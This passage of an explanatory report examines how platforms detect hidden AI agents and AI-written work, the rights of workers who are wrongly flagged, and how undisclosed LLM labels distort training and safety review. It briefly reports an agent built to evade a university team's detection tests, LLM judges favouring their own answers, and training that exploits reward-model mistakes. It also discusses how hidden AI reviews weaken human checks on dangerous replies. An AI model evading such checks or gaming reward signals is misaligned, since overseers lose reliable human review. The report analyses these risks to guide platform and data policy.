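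The case of Minh Vong, from Maryland, is closest to the example of the woman in Madrid because his identity was real. He showed his own driving licence and US passport in a video interview for a software job. After the company hired him, a man in Shenyang, China, did the work through remote-access software. Vong got jobs this way at 13 companies, which paid more than $970,000 for work he mostly didn't do. A better document check would still have approved him. Chapman's workers and Vong held ordinary remote jobs, so only the Didenko case directly concerns freelance sites.

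These prosecutions were based on borrowed and stolen identities, not AI. But in January 2025 the FBI warned that North Korean IT workers were using AI and face-swapping software in video interviews to hide who they were. Using AI to pass as somebody else is different from having an AI agent do the job, though a worker could do both.

### Proof of personhood

Proof of personhood is a way of showing that an account belongs to a real person who doesn't already have one, without necessarily showing who that person is. Adler, Hitzig, Jain and colleagues (2024) set out the idea in *Personhood Credentials*. A credential of this kind could work as follows:

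1. An issuer, such as a government office, checks that the applicant is a real person who hasn't already received a credential. It might use a tax number or a visit in person.
2. The applicant's phone creates a secret number. The issuer certifies a scrambled version of it, without learning the number itself.
3. When the person joins a platform, the phone combines the secret with the platform's name to calculate a pseudonym.
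4. The phone sends the platform the pseudonym and a zero-knowledge proof, which is a mathematical demonstration that the pseudonym comes from a certified secret without revealing which one.

In a simple version, the third step is

pseudonym = H(secret, platform name),

where H is a function that is easy to calculate but practically impossible to reverse. If the same person tries to open a second account on Prolific, the calculation gives the same pseudonym, and Prolific can refuse. On Upwork it gives an unrelated pseudonym, so the two companies can't work out that they have the same worker.

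The mathematics stops one credential from being used for two accounts on a platform, but only the issuer can stop a person from getting two credentials. If a platform accepts five issuers who don't compare their records, one person might be able to open five accounts.

World ID, from a project that OpenAI's Sam Altman co-founded, enforces the limit with iris scans. A device called an Orb photographs a person's irises and converts the images into a numerical code, which the system compares with the codes of everyone already enrolled. If there is no match, the person gets a World ID on their phone. A website that accepts World ID receives a proof like the one above, without the person's name or iris code.

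World uses irises because they distinguish people more reliably than faces do, and checking that someone is new is much harder than matching a selfie to a passport. Suppose a face comparison wrongly matches one pair of strangers in 10,000. That is accurate enough for one selfie and one passport, but a panel that compares each newcomer with 200,000 existing participants would get about 20 false matches per newcomer. A stricter threshold reduces false matches but lets more duplicates through.

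None of the platforms in the table lists World ID or any other personhood credential among its checks. The closest equivalent on a site that pays participants is Askable's face check, which people can choose instead of showing a document when they register. Askable's supplier, Jumio, turns a still image into a "faceprint", a numerical pattern that it uses to confirm that the account is unique to that person. Jumio, not Askable, holds the image and the faceprint.

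### Exclusion, privacy and renting

All of these schemes exclude some people. An ordinary identity check excludes anyone without an accepted document, although Upwork takes some refugee and asylum papers. Mercor's check also requires a fairly recent phone. World ID requires a trip to an Orb, which may be in another city or country. A personhood credential would depend on an issuer that everyone trusts and can reach. It could also make a mistaken ban much worse, because the banned person could never get a second credential and start again. Nobody doubts that a Kenyan worker is a person when a vendor excludes him because of where he lives, so none of these schemes would help him.

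Ordinary identity checks protect privacy the least. Upwork deletes its copy of an identity document after 30 days, but its supplier keeps selfies for up to three years. On 27 October 2026, the campaign group noyb filed five complaints against Scale AI under EU data protection law. noyb's *AI training platform Outlier illegally surveils European platform workers* accuses the company of forcing workers through "invasive biometric verification" to earn money. EconoTimes reports that Scale called the allegations "unfounded and inaccurate" and said it discloses its practices and obtains consent. Regulators haven't yet ruled on the complaints.

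World ID reveals much less to a website, but it still requires an iris scan. In March 2024, Spain's data protection authority ordered the project to stop collecting biometric data, and in May 2025, Kenya's High Court ordered it to delete the biometric data it had collected there. A credential based on an existing tax number would avoid collecting new biometric data, but it would rely on the state.

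The privacy gain would also be smaller on a work platform than on a discussion forum. Work platforms often need workers' names for tax, payments or sanctions checks, so they couldn't rely on pseudonyms alone. They could still use pseudonyms to hide workers' identities from clients and researchers.

Account renting is the hardest problem for all three. If each person can have only one account, a fraudster who wants 500 accounts has to find 500 willing people, which costs money and means that any of the 500 could report the fraud. Renting may still be profitable. Someone running an agent as cheap as Westwood's (five cents a survey) could give the account's owner half of a $1.50 reward and keep 70 cents.

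In 2023 the cryptocurrency press reported a black market in China for World IDs that people in other countries had registered. World later added a face check, in which the phone compares a new selfie with the picture the Orb took. Like Prolific's unannounced selfie, this makes a sold credential much less useful but does little to stop an owner who is willing to take the selfie for the buyer.

*Personhood Credentials* acknowledges that people could lend their credentials or let an AI system use them. A platform can reduce lending by asking for selfies more often, particularly at the start of a work session or before a large payment. The selfies would confirm that the owner was present at those moments, but the platform would still need behavioural tests during the task to learn whether she did the work or watched an agent do it.

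## Wrongful flags, appeals and workers' rights

When agents are rare, even a good test for them mostly accuses people. Suppose agents produce 0.1% of a million submissions, and a test catches 95% of them and wrongly flags 1% of humans. It flags 950 of the 1,000 agent submissions and 9,990 of the 999,000 human ones, so only about 9% of the flags are correct. With a false-positive rate of 0.01%, the test wrongly flags about 100 human submissions, and about 90% of its flags are correct. In general,

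share of flags that are correct = (a × d) ÷ (a × d + (1 − a) × f),

where a is the share of submissions that come from agents, d is the detection rate and f is the false-positive rate. Catching every agent would barely help in the first case, because the share of correct flags would rise only from 8.7% to 9.1%.

### What automatic rejection would cost

At $1.50 a submission, automatically rejecting every flagged submission in the first case would save $1,425 in payments to agents but withhold $14,985 from people who had done the work. Excluding the same submissions from the analysis would lose only 1% of the human responses, which most researchers could accept. A flag that is far too weak to justify refusing to pay can therefore still justify excluding an answer, which supports Prolific's policy of treating the two decisions separately.

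Even at a false-positive rate of 0.01%, about one flag in ten is wrong. For 99% of flags to be correct, the rate would have to be about 0.001%. The published tests are much too small to establish rates this low. If a test flags none of n people known to be human, the true rate is probably below about 3 ÷ n, so demonstrating a rate of 0.01% would take about 30,000 people. The university team that tested people in person had 211, and Prolific's pilot had about 125.

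Small error rates also add up for regular participants. The workers whose chat histories Sehgal and colleagues examined had completed about 1,750 studies each. If every study ran a test with a 0.01% false-positive rate, about 16% of such workers would get at least one wrongful flag. At 1%, each would get 17 or 18 on average. In practice, the errors would probably fall repeatedly on the same people, because a test that wrongly flags someone because of their equipment or habits is likely to do so again.

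### Who gets flagged by mistake

Paste and typing checks are most likely to wrongly flag people who dictate their answers or draft them elsewhere, perhaps to avoid losing work if a page crashes. A worker who navigates by keyboard because she can't see a cursor or hold a mouse leaves no mouse path to analyse, and if she uses a screen reader, it may read out a hidden instruction meant only for AI agents. Requiring two failed tests before flagging her wouldn't protect her if the same software makes her fail both.

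Browser extensions can cause a different kind of wrongful flag. Upwork warns freelancers that some convenience tools generate activity resembling data scraping, even if the freelancer isn't knowingly automating anything. The system may correctly detect that software sent the requests, but that doesn't show that software wrote the freelancer's proposals or did her work. Upwork will suspend her again if she keeps using the tool.

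AI-text detectors have a history of wrongly flagging people who write in a second language. In 2023 a Stanford team led by Weixin Liang ran seven detectors on 91 English essays by non-native speakers, and on average the detectors labelled more than half of the essays AI-written. They rarely mislabelled essays by American schoolchildren. The detectors treated predictable wording as a sign of AI, and people with a smaller vocabulary tend to write more predictably.

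That result can't provide an error rate for today's checks, because detectors have changed since 2023 and Prolific's LLM check relies on behaviour rather than wording. But people working in a second language may switch tabs to look up a word or paste from a translator, so a behavioural check could also disadvantage them.

A single published error rate can hide such differences. Prolific's figure of 0.6% would still be correct if second-language writers made up a tenth of participants and the checks wrongly flagged 4% of them and about 0.2% of everyone else. The 4% is hypothetical, but ruling it out would require separate error rates for each group.

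### From a warning to a permanent block

Rejecting a survey submission costs the participant one payment and harms their record, but on a freelance marketplace a single decision can end several jobs at once. Upwork chooses between three main responses, depending on how serious the violation is and whether the person has broken the rules before:

- A warning, sometimes with a request to edit or remove something, leaves the account active.
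- A restriction lets a freelancer finish her current work, but she can't bid for jobs or start new contracts until she fixes the problem.
- A block cancels her contracts and bars her permanently. Upwork closes any new account she opens.

According to Upwork (2026), restrictions generally also prevent people from receiving payments.

Clients can start this process by reporting a freelancer. None of the reasons on Upwork's reporting menu mentions AI. The closest reason is that the person in the profile is not the person doing the work. In 2025 Upwork received 240,800 user reports of all kinds and acted on about a third of them.

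### What Upwork's appeal figures show

Upwork's staff review every appeal by hand. In 2025 the company received 110,487 appeals against content-moderation suspensions and approved 32,980 of them, or about 30%. The median review took eight hours.

This doesn't mean that 30% of suspensions were wrong. People with a good case are presumably more likely to appeal, while some who were wrongly suspended may give up. Upwork also reverses decisions when new details emerge or its policy has changed. The figures include clients and cover many kinds of violation, so they don't show how many freelancers Upwork wrongly accused of using AI or a bot.

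Wrongful suspensions seem to be common in other gig work. *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) cites a Human Rights Watch survey of platform workers in Texas. Nearly a third said an algorithm had deactivated their accounts at least once, and nearly half of those workers were later cleared. The survey relies on self-reports and doesn't measure accusations of AI use.

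Survey participants have less reason to appeal than freelancers do. If an appeal takes 15 minutes and has a 30% chance of recovering $1.50, it works out to an average of $1.80 an hour. A participant might still appeal to protect her record, but a low number of appeals isn't good evidence that a panel makes few mistakes.

### How a 95% accurate model can be wrong half the time

Upwork also sets accuracy thresholds for the automated models that judge job posts. A model must sustain at least 90% accuracy for mild actions, such as educational messages, and at least 95% for permanent account blocks. These thresholds apply to posts written by clients, not to the detection of AI in freelancers' work, but they illustrate a general problem. Accuracy normally means the share of all decisions that are correct:

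accuracy = (violations caught + innocent cases cleared) ÷ all cases.

Suppose 5,000 of 100,000 job posts break the rules. A model that never flags anything is 95% accurate, and so is one that catches all 5,000 violations but wrongly flags 5,000 legitimate posts. Their false-positive rates are zero and 5.3%, and half of the second model's flags are wrong. If Upwork instead uses "accuracy" to mean the share of flags that are correct, its threshold would allow one in every 20 blocks to be wrongful.

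Human review can catch some of these errors. In 2025 Upwork staff reviewed 62.8% of the job-post takedowns that its models proposed, and its systems carried out the rest automatically. When freelancers list a packaged service in Upwork's Project Catalog, an automated system initially accepts or rejects the listing without human review.

### Reasons, a human decision and a review

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024), known as the Platform Work Directive, required member states to write new protections into national law by 2 December 2026. If a platform suspects a worker of letting an agent do her tasks, the directive requires roughly the following:

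1. By her first working day, the platform has told her what its automated systems monitor, which main factors affect their decisions, and on what grounds it suspends accounts or refuses payment.
2. A human being makes any decision to restrict, suspend or close her account.
3. If an automated system made or supported the decision, she gets written reasons no later than the day it takes effect, and a contact person with whom she can discuss it.
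4. If she asks for a review, the platform sends a substantiated written reply within two weeks.
5. If the decision infringed her rights, the platform corrects it or, where that is impossible, compensates her.

A refusal to pay also requires written reasons if an automated system made or supported the decision. But a human has to make the decision only if it affects the worker's account or causes "equivalent detriment", and rejecting one $1.50 survey may not be serious enough to qualify. It is also unclear who owes the worker reasons when a researcher refuses to pay because of a rating the platform supplied. Offering a flagged worker fewer tasks without telling her counts as restricting her account, according to the directive's preamble.

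Human review adds little if the reviewer sees only a label such as "Low" and approves it. The directive therefore requires the staff who oversee automated systems to have the training and authority to override them. In the opening example, even careful reviewers who cleared 90% of the wrongly flagged submissions and confirmed 95% of the flagged agents would still uphold the flags on about 1,000 human submissions, along with 900 from agents.

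The directive also limits how platforms can look for fraud. A platform may compare a worker's selfie with her own earlier photo, but it cannot identify her by searching a database of many people's faces. This could rule out some checks for duplicate accounts. Platforms also cannot process personal data to infer a disability. A platform that wants to protect screen-reader users from false flags would therefore be safer letting them declare their software than trying to detect it.

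The Digital Services Act, a separate EU law, has applied in full since February 2024 and needs no national version. An online platform that suspends a user for breaking its terms must generally give reasons, and larger platforms must also offer a complaints process in which decisions aren't fully automated. Users can then take the dispute to a certified outside body, whose decision isn't binding. Upwork received no notice of any such dispute in 2025, although more than 77,000 of that year's appeals failed. The act is mainly about sites that publish users' content, so it may not help someone suspended by a research panel.

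### Which workers the directive covers

The EU's Platform Work Directive covers work that people perform in the EU, wherever the platform has its headquarters. A freelancer working in Portugal through an American marketplace could benefit, but a contractor who labels data for a German company from Nairobi could not. Self-employed people also get most of its rights concerning automated decisions.

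The directive applies only to platforms that organise people's paid work and use automated systems to monitor those people or make decisions about them. Its preamble gives crowdwork platforms as a possible example and excludes sites that merely list offers. A marketplace that matches clients with freelancers and handles their payments seems likely to qualify. Research panels are a less certain case, because a court might have to decide whether answering a survey is work.

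Some freelancers don't get the directive's rights to written reasons and review because they count as "business users" under a 2019 EU regulation with its own protections. A proposed package to simplify EU law would repeal that regulation, according to Göhsl's *The EU May Repeal P2B Regulation as Part of Its Digital Omnibus* (2026). A paper published on the Dutch government website Officiële bekendmakingen argues that business users should permanently keep protections such as notice before termination. The outcome is still open, though national governments agreed their negotiating position on the package on 21 October, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026).

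### Four countries on time

Haász (2026) reports in *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre* that only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia met the Platform Work Directive's deadline. Bulgaria, Sweden and the Czech Republic had implemented parts of it. The Czech government has drafted a fuller law, and Szabová (2026), in *Czech Republic progresses implementation of the Platform Work Directive*, expects its key provisions to take effect on 1 January 2027. Simet and Bacciarelli counted eight countries, including Germany and Denmark, that had not published a draft by the start of December.

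Workers generally can't enforce the directive against a private company until their country passes its own law. They can still rely on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which restricts significant decisions that are fully automated. In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority used it to fine Uber €824,990,000 for deactivating drivers' accounts without any human involvement, according to *Automated decisions* (2026), a statement by the French regulator CNIL. Some of the deactivations were temporary suspensions for suspected fraud, much like those that follow suspected AI use.

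The fine gives platforms a strong reason not to automate suspensions, but it came six years after the drivers' original complaint. Sterling reports in *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* that Uber will appeal. A platform might try to avoid this GDPR rule by having an employee approve each automated decision. The directive makes that harder because it also gives workers rights to reasons and review when a system only supports a decision.

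### Secret tests and the right to answer them

Platforms have a good argument for keeping their detection methods secret, since the one designer who knew the university team's tests built an agent that got past nearly all of them. If a platform fully explained every suspension, fraudsters could gradually learn the same information from the explanations.

A worker who learns only that her submission looked inauthentic can't defend herself. If the platform tells her that a 400-character answer appeared after 15 key presses, she can produce her draft or explain that she uses dictation. The platform can disclose that much without revealing its exact thresholds or how it combines signals.

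The directive seems to require at least this level of openness. Platforms must disclose the main factors behind automated decisions and their relative importance, so they could not simply cite a secret test. National courts can also order a platform to hand over confidential evidence and must be able to protect it, so an expert could examine a detector without making its method public. Few people would go to court over a $1.50 survey, so an independent audit that published false-positive rates for different groups would help many more workers.

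Some signals may stop working if the platform reveals anything about them. The platform can still use such a signal to decide whom to check again, for example with a short supervised task, and base any suspension on evidence it is willing to show the worker.

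## What hidden AI answers do to the human feedback used to train AI

AI-written answers that go unnoticed in a survey distort one study, but if a data vendor overlooks them, an AI developer may train a model on them and pass the distortion on to everyone who uses it. Some contractors secretly use LLMs for this work, and vendors have dismissed people for it. No public data show how much of this AI-written output ends up in training data. But simple arithmetic shows that a minority of hidden AI labels can do real damage, and that a standard quality check may even favor them.

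### How a contractor's work becomes training data

Developers first train an LLM to predict text from a huge collection of documents. Human labour comes in mainly at the later stages, as Privacy International's *Humans in the AI loop* explains, when developers use labelled examples and rankings to teach the model which responses are good. Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether her landlord can keep the deposit because of a scuffed wall. A contractor might produce any of the following:

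- **An example.** She writes the reply an ideal chatbot would give. The developer then adjusts the model so that it becomes more likely to produce those words in answer to a question like this.
- **A comparison.** She reads two replies from the model and picks the better one. The developer uses many such choices to train a reward model, which gives any reply a score, and then trains the chatbot to write replies that score highly.
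- **A rubric.** She writes a checklist for a good reply, with items such as "asks which country the tenant lives in". Another AI model can then mark the chatbot's attempts against the list, and the marks serve as the score.

Developers want rubrics because most kinds of work have no automatic test. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026) points out that a computer can check whether code runs, but not whether a financial analysis or advertising copy is good. AI companies have therefore paid professionals billions of dollars in total to describe good work. One of these professionals was Katya (a pseudonym), a content marketer who had lost her job to ChatGPT. On her first Mercor project, several hundred people wrote questions, ideal answers and checklists of what made those answers ideal. Each task took hours, and managers referred to the developer only as "the client".

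A careless rubric can affect thousands of replies, rather than the two in a single comparison, because the developer may use it to mark every attempt the new model makes at that question. If a contractor has a chatbot draft the rubric, the new model learns to meet an older model's criteria for good advertising copy.

Reward models usually rely on the Bradley–Terry formula, which statisticians have used since the 1950s to turn pairwise contests into a ranking:

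probability that A beats B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(score of B − score of A)).

For each label, the training program raises the score of the chosen reply a little and lowers the score of the other, with a bigger change when the choice was unexpected. If a share p of labels prefers A, these changes balance when

score of A − score of B = ln(p ÷ (1 − p)).

If 60% of labelers prefer one answer in a pair, the gap between the two answers' reward scores is 0.41, and if labelers split evenly, it is zero. In practice, most pairs get only one or two labels, so the reward model learns from the pattern across many similar pairs.

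### When 30% of the labels come from an LLM

Suppose people prefer reply A, which is long and courteous, to the blunter reply B 60% of the time, while an LLM prefers A 90% of the time. If 30% of the labels secretly come from the LLM, the developer records a preference for A of

0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 90% = 69%.

The score gap rises from 0.41 to 0.80, so it nearly doubles even though most of the labels are genuine.

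Developers usually check such data by having two people label the same pair and measuring how often they agree. Two independent human labels agree 0.6² + 0.4² = 52% of the time. With the LLM's labels mixed in, agreement rises to 0.69² + 0.31² = 57%, and the developer may conclude that the contractors are taking more care. Careless contractors lower agreement, as the table shows.

| Source of the labels | Preference for A | Score gap | Two labels agree | B's share of replies after training |
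|---|---|---|---|---|
| All from attentive people | 60% | 0.41 | 52% | 12% |
| 30% from people clicking at random | 57% | 0.28 | 51% | 20% |
| 30% from the LLM | 69% | 0.80 | 57% | 2% |

The last column applies a standard training objective, which rewards high scores but penalises the chatbot for moving far from its original behaviour. If the chatbot gave A and B equally often before training, the odds of A afterwards are e^(gap ÷ β), where β sets the strength of the penalty (0.2 in this table). Real training never reaches this ideal exactly, but the calculation shows how a nine-point error in the labels can nearly eliminate a kind of reply that 40% of people prefer.

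Hiring more people per item doesn't help. If the developer takes a majority vote of three labels, A wins 65% of the time with human labels and 77% with the contaminated ones, so the error grows from nine to 12 points.

Adding LLM labels doesn't always raise agreement. If people prefer A 60% of the time and the LLM prefers it 10% of the time, a mix with 30% LLM labels is 55% for B, and agreement falls slightly, to just over 50%. The LLM needs to supply only a fifth of the labels to make the split even. The harm is greatest where people and models disagree, and a developer who can't tell human labels from LLM labels doesn't know which cases those are.

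### Contractors caught using AI

The best recent evidence comes from *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026), which draws on internal documents and interviews with three contractors working on OpenAI's models. Two said people had lost their jobs for using AI. One of these said it happened "all the time" and that "tons" had been caught in a group of thousands. Another contractor admitted to using AI and shared what appeared to be a termination letter citing problems with the "authenticity" of the work. Two of the three worked for Mercor, whose spokesperson confirmed that the company removes people it finds using AI to complete tasks.

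This shows that some contractors use LLMs and that vendors catch some of them, but not how many contractors do it. "Tons" could mean 50 people out of 5,000, which is only 1%. The number of people dismissed also doesn't show how many labels were produced with LLMs.

Scale AI had a similar problem earlier. Landymore's *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into* summarises internal documents that Inc. magazine obtained about Bulba Experts, a programme that trained Google's AI. Between March 2023 and April 2024, contributors flooded it with what the documents called spam, including gibberish, false information and "GPT-generated thought processes". A former manager said that another team once "dumped 800 spammers" into the programme. Scale called the story inaccurate and said it had safeguards to remove spam before anything reached a customer. The documents are good evidence of what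 contractors submitted but much weaker evidence of what Google received, because the safeguards may have removed much of the AI-written material before it could train a Google model.

An anonymous worker on Outlier, Scale's platform, also said he had used AI for his training tasks against the rules. "Bob", as he is called in an article that the forum user Infrapink reposted, said Outlier then promoted him to a job that included catching others who did the same. He said management wavered between mild tolerance and an outright ban. This is one unverified account, though it fits the Scale documents.

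No comparable reporting about Surge AI seems to exist. Its founder, Edwin Chen, has said the company built systems to measure the quality of work and remove bad contributors, but that doesn't show how many of those contributors used an LLM. Court records don't provide such figures either, because the public lawsuits against Scale and Mercor mostly concern pay, dismissals and data protection.

Outlier's pay rules give contractors an obvious motive to use a chatbot. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* describes an on-screen timer that cuts the pay rate once the allotted time runs out and, on some projects, cancels payment if the contractor still hasn't finished. One language specialist said that most one-hour tasks are too hard to do in an hour. A teacher in the United States spent two hours reworking a document, then faced getting no pay because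 of one persistent error. Saving 20 minutes with a chatbot could determine whether someone in that position gets paid. Some of the people doing this work have rented somebody else's account, so the vendor may have vetted the wrong person.

Labels can also be bad for reasons other than hidden AI use. Cox spoke to a fourth contractor, who sometimes picked the worst reply to sabotage the model and sometimes chose at random. A developer that removed every AI-generated label would still have that contractor's choices in its data.

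### Different rules on correcting grammar

Under Mercor's *LLM Usage Policy*, a contractor who chooses between two replies and writes a paragraph explaining her choice can ask ChatGPT to correct her English or lightly change her phrasing and tone, as long as the ideas and structure are hers. The policy forbids using an LLM to judge a model's replies or to write the explanation. Mercor told Cox that its contracts "strictly prohibit the use of LLMs to complete projects", which sounds stricter but is compatible with the policy if correcting a sentence doesn't count as completing a project.

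The same contractor would break the rules at Handshake AI, whose *Original Work and Prohibition on Usage of LLMs Policy* bans even LLM-based grammar tools unless the company has authorised them in writing. Reviewers on the OpenAI work that Cox describes must not use Grammarly or AI translation either. Outlier's *Community Guidelines* don't mention LLMs, but they forbid bots, scripts and "third-party materials or tools" unless an administrator requires them, which seems to cover ChatGPT. Mindrift bans AI-generated work unless a task explicitly allows it, and may cancel payments to contractors who break this rule or ban them permanently.

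There is a case for applying the stricter rule to training data. Correcting a survey participant's grammar doesn't change their opinion, but an AI developer may be training its model on the contractor's actual sentences. If a thousand contractors polish their examples with the same chatbot, the model learns that chatbot's style. When contractors compare answers, the developer may use only which one they chose, and in that case Mercor's looser rule does little harm.

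Confidentiality is a separate reason for a ban. Cox (2026), in *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, found contractors reading real ChatGPT conversations, some containing sensitive personal information. A contractor who pastes one into an outside chatbot passes a stranger's private messages to another company, even if the resulting label is good. iMerit's *AI Training & Integrity* gives this kind of leak as a reason to keep clients' material out of LLMs.

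### What vendors monitor

Scale's supervisors were once advised to run submissions through ZeroGPT, an AI-text detector. But the reviewers Cox describes are told not to use GPTZero or any similar tool, because such tools "are not reliable", and to judge the overall pattern instead. They look for repetitive wording, punctuation typical of AI and work that arrives very quickly. These signs help with written examples and rubrics, but not with a comparison made with one click.

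Vendors therefore also watch the contractor's screen. According to Mercor's *Account Security and Conduct*, software called Insightful takes a few screenshots an hour and collects activity signals while the contractor's timer is running. Bob said he looked for chatbots in similar screenshots at Outlier. This method finds habitual use much more easily than occasional use. If the software takes six screenshots an hour at random moments, and a chatbot is on screen for two minutes of that hour, there is an 18% chance that at least one screenshot shows it. Over 40 such hours, the chance is above 99%, though someone would have to look at all 240 images to be sure of finding it.

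Screenshots also create a new risk for contractors. The Jerusalem Post reports that workers brought at least seven lawsuits after a large data breach at Mercor. One alleges that the company exposed screenshots of workers' computers, recorded interviews and facial biometric data. Mercor denies wrongdoing.

Handshake AI requires contractors to keep their notes and drafts for at least 90 days after delivering the work, and it can demand them as evidence. If it suspects that a contractor used an LLM, it suspends payment and may let the contractor prove otherwise, most obviously with the drafts. An Outlier contractor may have no such evidence, because Outlier forbids keeping records of project material outside its own systems.

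Wrongful accusations happen. TechRepublic's *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files* describes publicly accessible spreadsheets in which Scale had marked contractors as "cheating", and other files that named people it had "mistakenly banned". The reviewers on the OpenAI projects may not tell a contractor why they suspect AI, so the contractor has little chance to answer a mistaken suspicion.

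### What experiments with AI labels have found

In nearly all published experiments, the researchers know which labels came from an LLM. These experiments show how AI labels affect a model, but they can't show how many are hidden in commercial data.

When contractors secretly use AI to write examples, the most predictable effect is a loss of variety. In *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?*, Padmakumar and He (2023) had people write argumentative essays alone, with the LLM GPT-3, or with InstructGPT, a version OpenAI had trained on human feedback. Using InstructGPT made the essays more alike, but using GPT-3 did not. The similarity came mainly from the text InstructGPT supplied, while the text people wrote themselves stayed as varied as before. This suggests that a contractor who writes her own draft and accepts a few corrections does much less harm than one who accepts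 whole paragraphs.

LLMs also have biases as judges. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, found that GPT-4 agreed with human experts 85% of the time when neither side called a tie, slightly more often than the experts agreed with each other (81%). But when the researchers swapped the order of the two answers, GPT-4 gave the same verdict only 65% of the time. Compared with human judges, it also seemed to favour its own answers by about ten percentage points, and an early Claude model by about 25, though the researchers thought they had too little data to be sure. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) later found that the better LLMs were at recognising their own writing, the more strongly they favoured it.

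Today's models may have smaller biases, but the direction of those biases matters for human feedback. A contractor comparing two ChatGPT replies is quite likely to ask ChatGPT which is better. If ChatGPT tends to pick the reply most like its own writing, training will reward the next model for writing like the previous one.

A model can pick up traits from another model's output even when the text shows no sign of them. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues gave an LLM a liking for owls, had it generate lists of numbers, and trained a second copy of the original model on those lists. The second model named owls as its favourite animal about 60% of the time, up from 12%, although the lists never mentioned an animal. The effect largely disappeared when the two models had different starting points. OpenAI contractors who secretly use ChatGPT may therefore pass on more hidden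 traits than those who use a rival's chatbot. But the second model was trained only on the first one's output, and nobody knows how much would carry over if undisclosed AI answers were a small share of the training data.

AI labels can also hide problems in training. *AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced a simulator that replaces human labellers with LLMs, and compared it with training on human preferences. With human labels, the chatbot improved at first and then got worse as it learned to exploit mistakes in the reward model. This decline didn't appear when the labels came from a single GPT-4 prompt. To reproduce it, the researchers had to use a mixture of simulated judges and flip a quarter of their labels at random. A developer whose "human" labels come partly from one LLM could therefore miss this decline.

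### Model collapse

News reports about hidden AI labels often mention model collapse, the decline that can occur when each generation of a model trains on the previous one's output. Rare material disappears first. If 1% of people would give a certain answer, a sample of 100 answers has a 37% chance of missing it (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37). A model trained on a sample without that answer can't learn it from the sample, so the next generation, trained on that model's output, is unlikely to learn it either.

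In a 2024 study in *Nature*, a team led by Ilia Shumailov trained successive versions of a small LLM, each on text generated by the one before. By the ninth generation, a passage about medieval architecture had degenerated into a list of jackrabbits with differently coloured tails. But when the researchers kept 10% of the original human text in each version's training data, the decline was minor.

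Other researchers objected that real developers don't throw away their old data. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, compared replacing the data in each generation with adding to it. In a simple statistical model, replacement makes the error grow in proportion to the number of generations. If the old data stay, each generation adds less error than the one before, and the total never exceeds

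1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + … = π²/6 ≈ 1.64

times the error of the first generation. Their experiments with language and image models also showed no collapse when data accumulated. Caswell (2026), in *The internet is full of AI slop*, reports newer research in which even tiny amounts of real data may be enough, and Parker (2026), in *AI Could Degrade by Learning from Other AIs*, describes another method of containing the problem.

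*Strong Model Collapse* (2024), by Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues, suggests that mixing real and synthetic data may not be enough. In the models it analyses, as little as 1% synthetic data can stop a larger dataset from improving the result. This doesn't contradict the earlier finding, because a model can stop improving without getting steadily worse.

Hidden AI labels from contractors are unlikely to cause model collapse alone. Collapse builds up over generations of models, mostly through the text they train on, and contractors supply only a small, heavily filtered part of the training data. Cox writes that some models already show signs of collapse, but bland and repetitive output has other possible causes, including ordinary preference training, as in the table above. The more plausible danger is that hidden AI answers weaken the protection that human data gives against collapse. A developer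 who keeps 10% human data for this purpose has only 7% if an LLM secretly wrote 30% of it.

### Developers also use AI feedback on purpose

The main objection to this concern is that AI developers deliberately train on AI labels, often with good results. In 2022 Anthropic introduced Constitutional AI, in which a model compares replies according to written principles and its choices replace human labels on harmfulness. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023), Lee, Phatale and colleagues at Google trained one model on AI preferences and another on human preferences. People preferred the AI-feedback model's summaries to those of a baseline trained on neither 71% of the time, and the human-feedback model's 73% of the time, which is not a significant difference. In a dialogue task, evaluators rated 88% of replies harmless after AI feedback and 76% after human feedback.

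AI labels can also be more accurate than careless human ones. Gilardi, Alizadeh and Kubli (2023) found that ChatGPT was on average about 25 percentage points more accurate than MTurk workers at classifying tweets, at roughly a thirtieth of the cost. When a task has a right answer, a contractor who secretly consults a good model may well improve the data, even if the developer overpays for it.

Deliberate AI feedback works partly because the developer controls it. Google's researchers knew which model produced the labels, chose its instructions and could compare its choices with those of people. With hidden labels, the model, the prompt and the share are all unknown, and the share may change from week to week. In the worked example, a developer who knew that 30% of the labels came from an LLM with a 90% preference for A could recover the human preference exactly:

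(69% − 0.3 × 90%) ÷ 0.7 = 60%.

Without those two numbers the developer can't make the correction, or know that it needs one.

*Hybrid Preferences* (2024), by Miranda, Wang and colleagues, trained a system to decide which comparisons people should label and which an LLM should label. Reward models trained on the mixture did better than those trained on only human or only AI labels. This is a strong argument for using AI labels, but it depends on knowing which labels came from AI.

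### Safety checks and human baselines

Hidden AI labels do most harm when the developer needs people as an independent check on AI. Suppose an AI judge looks for dangerous replies and misses 10% of them, and a human reviewer also misses 10%. If their mistakes are independent, both miss only 1%, or 100 out of 10,000 dangerous replies. Now suppose that 30% of the human reviews secretly come from the same judge and repeat its mistakes. The share that both miss rises to

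0.7 × 1% + 0.3 × 10% = 3.7%,

so 370 dangerous replies get through. The records would still show two reviews for every reply.

A developer might also measure how often its AI judge agrees with people before using it without human review. If the judge agrees with people 80% of the time, but 30% of the "human" labels come from a similar model that agrees with it 95% of the time, the measured agreement is 84.5%. The developer may then reduce human review because the judge looks more reliable than it is.

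Human baselines, the scores people get on a test that researchers compare with a model's score, have the same weakness. For GPQA, a set of very difficult science questions, Rein, Hou and colleagues (2023) had skilled people from other fields attempt the questions with full access to the web but no AI assistants. They got 34% right. If they had secretly taken a fifth of their answers from a chatbot that was right 80% of the time, the baseline would have been 43%. A model that scored 40% would then have seemed to be below the human level when it was above it.

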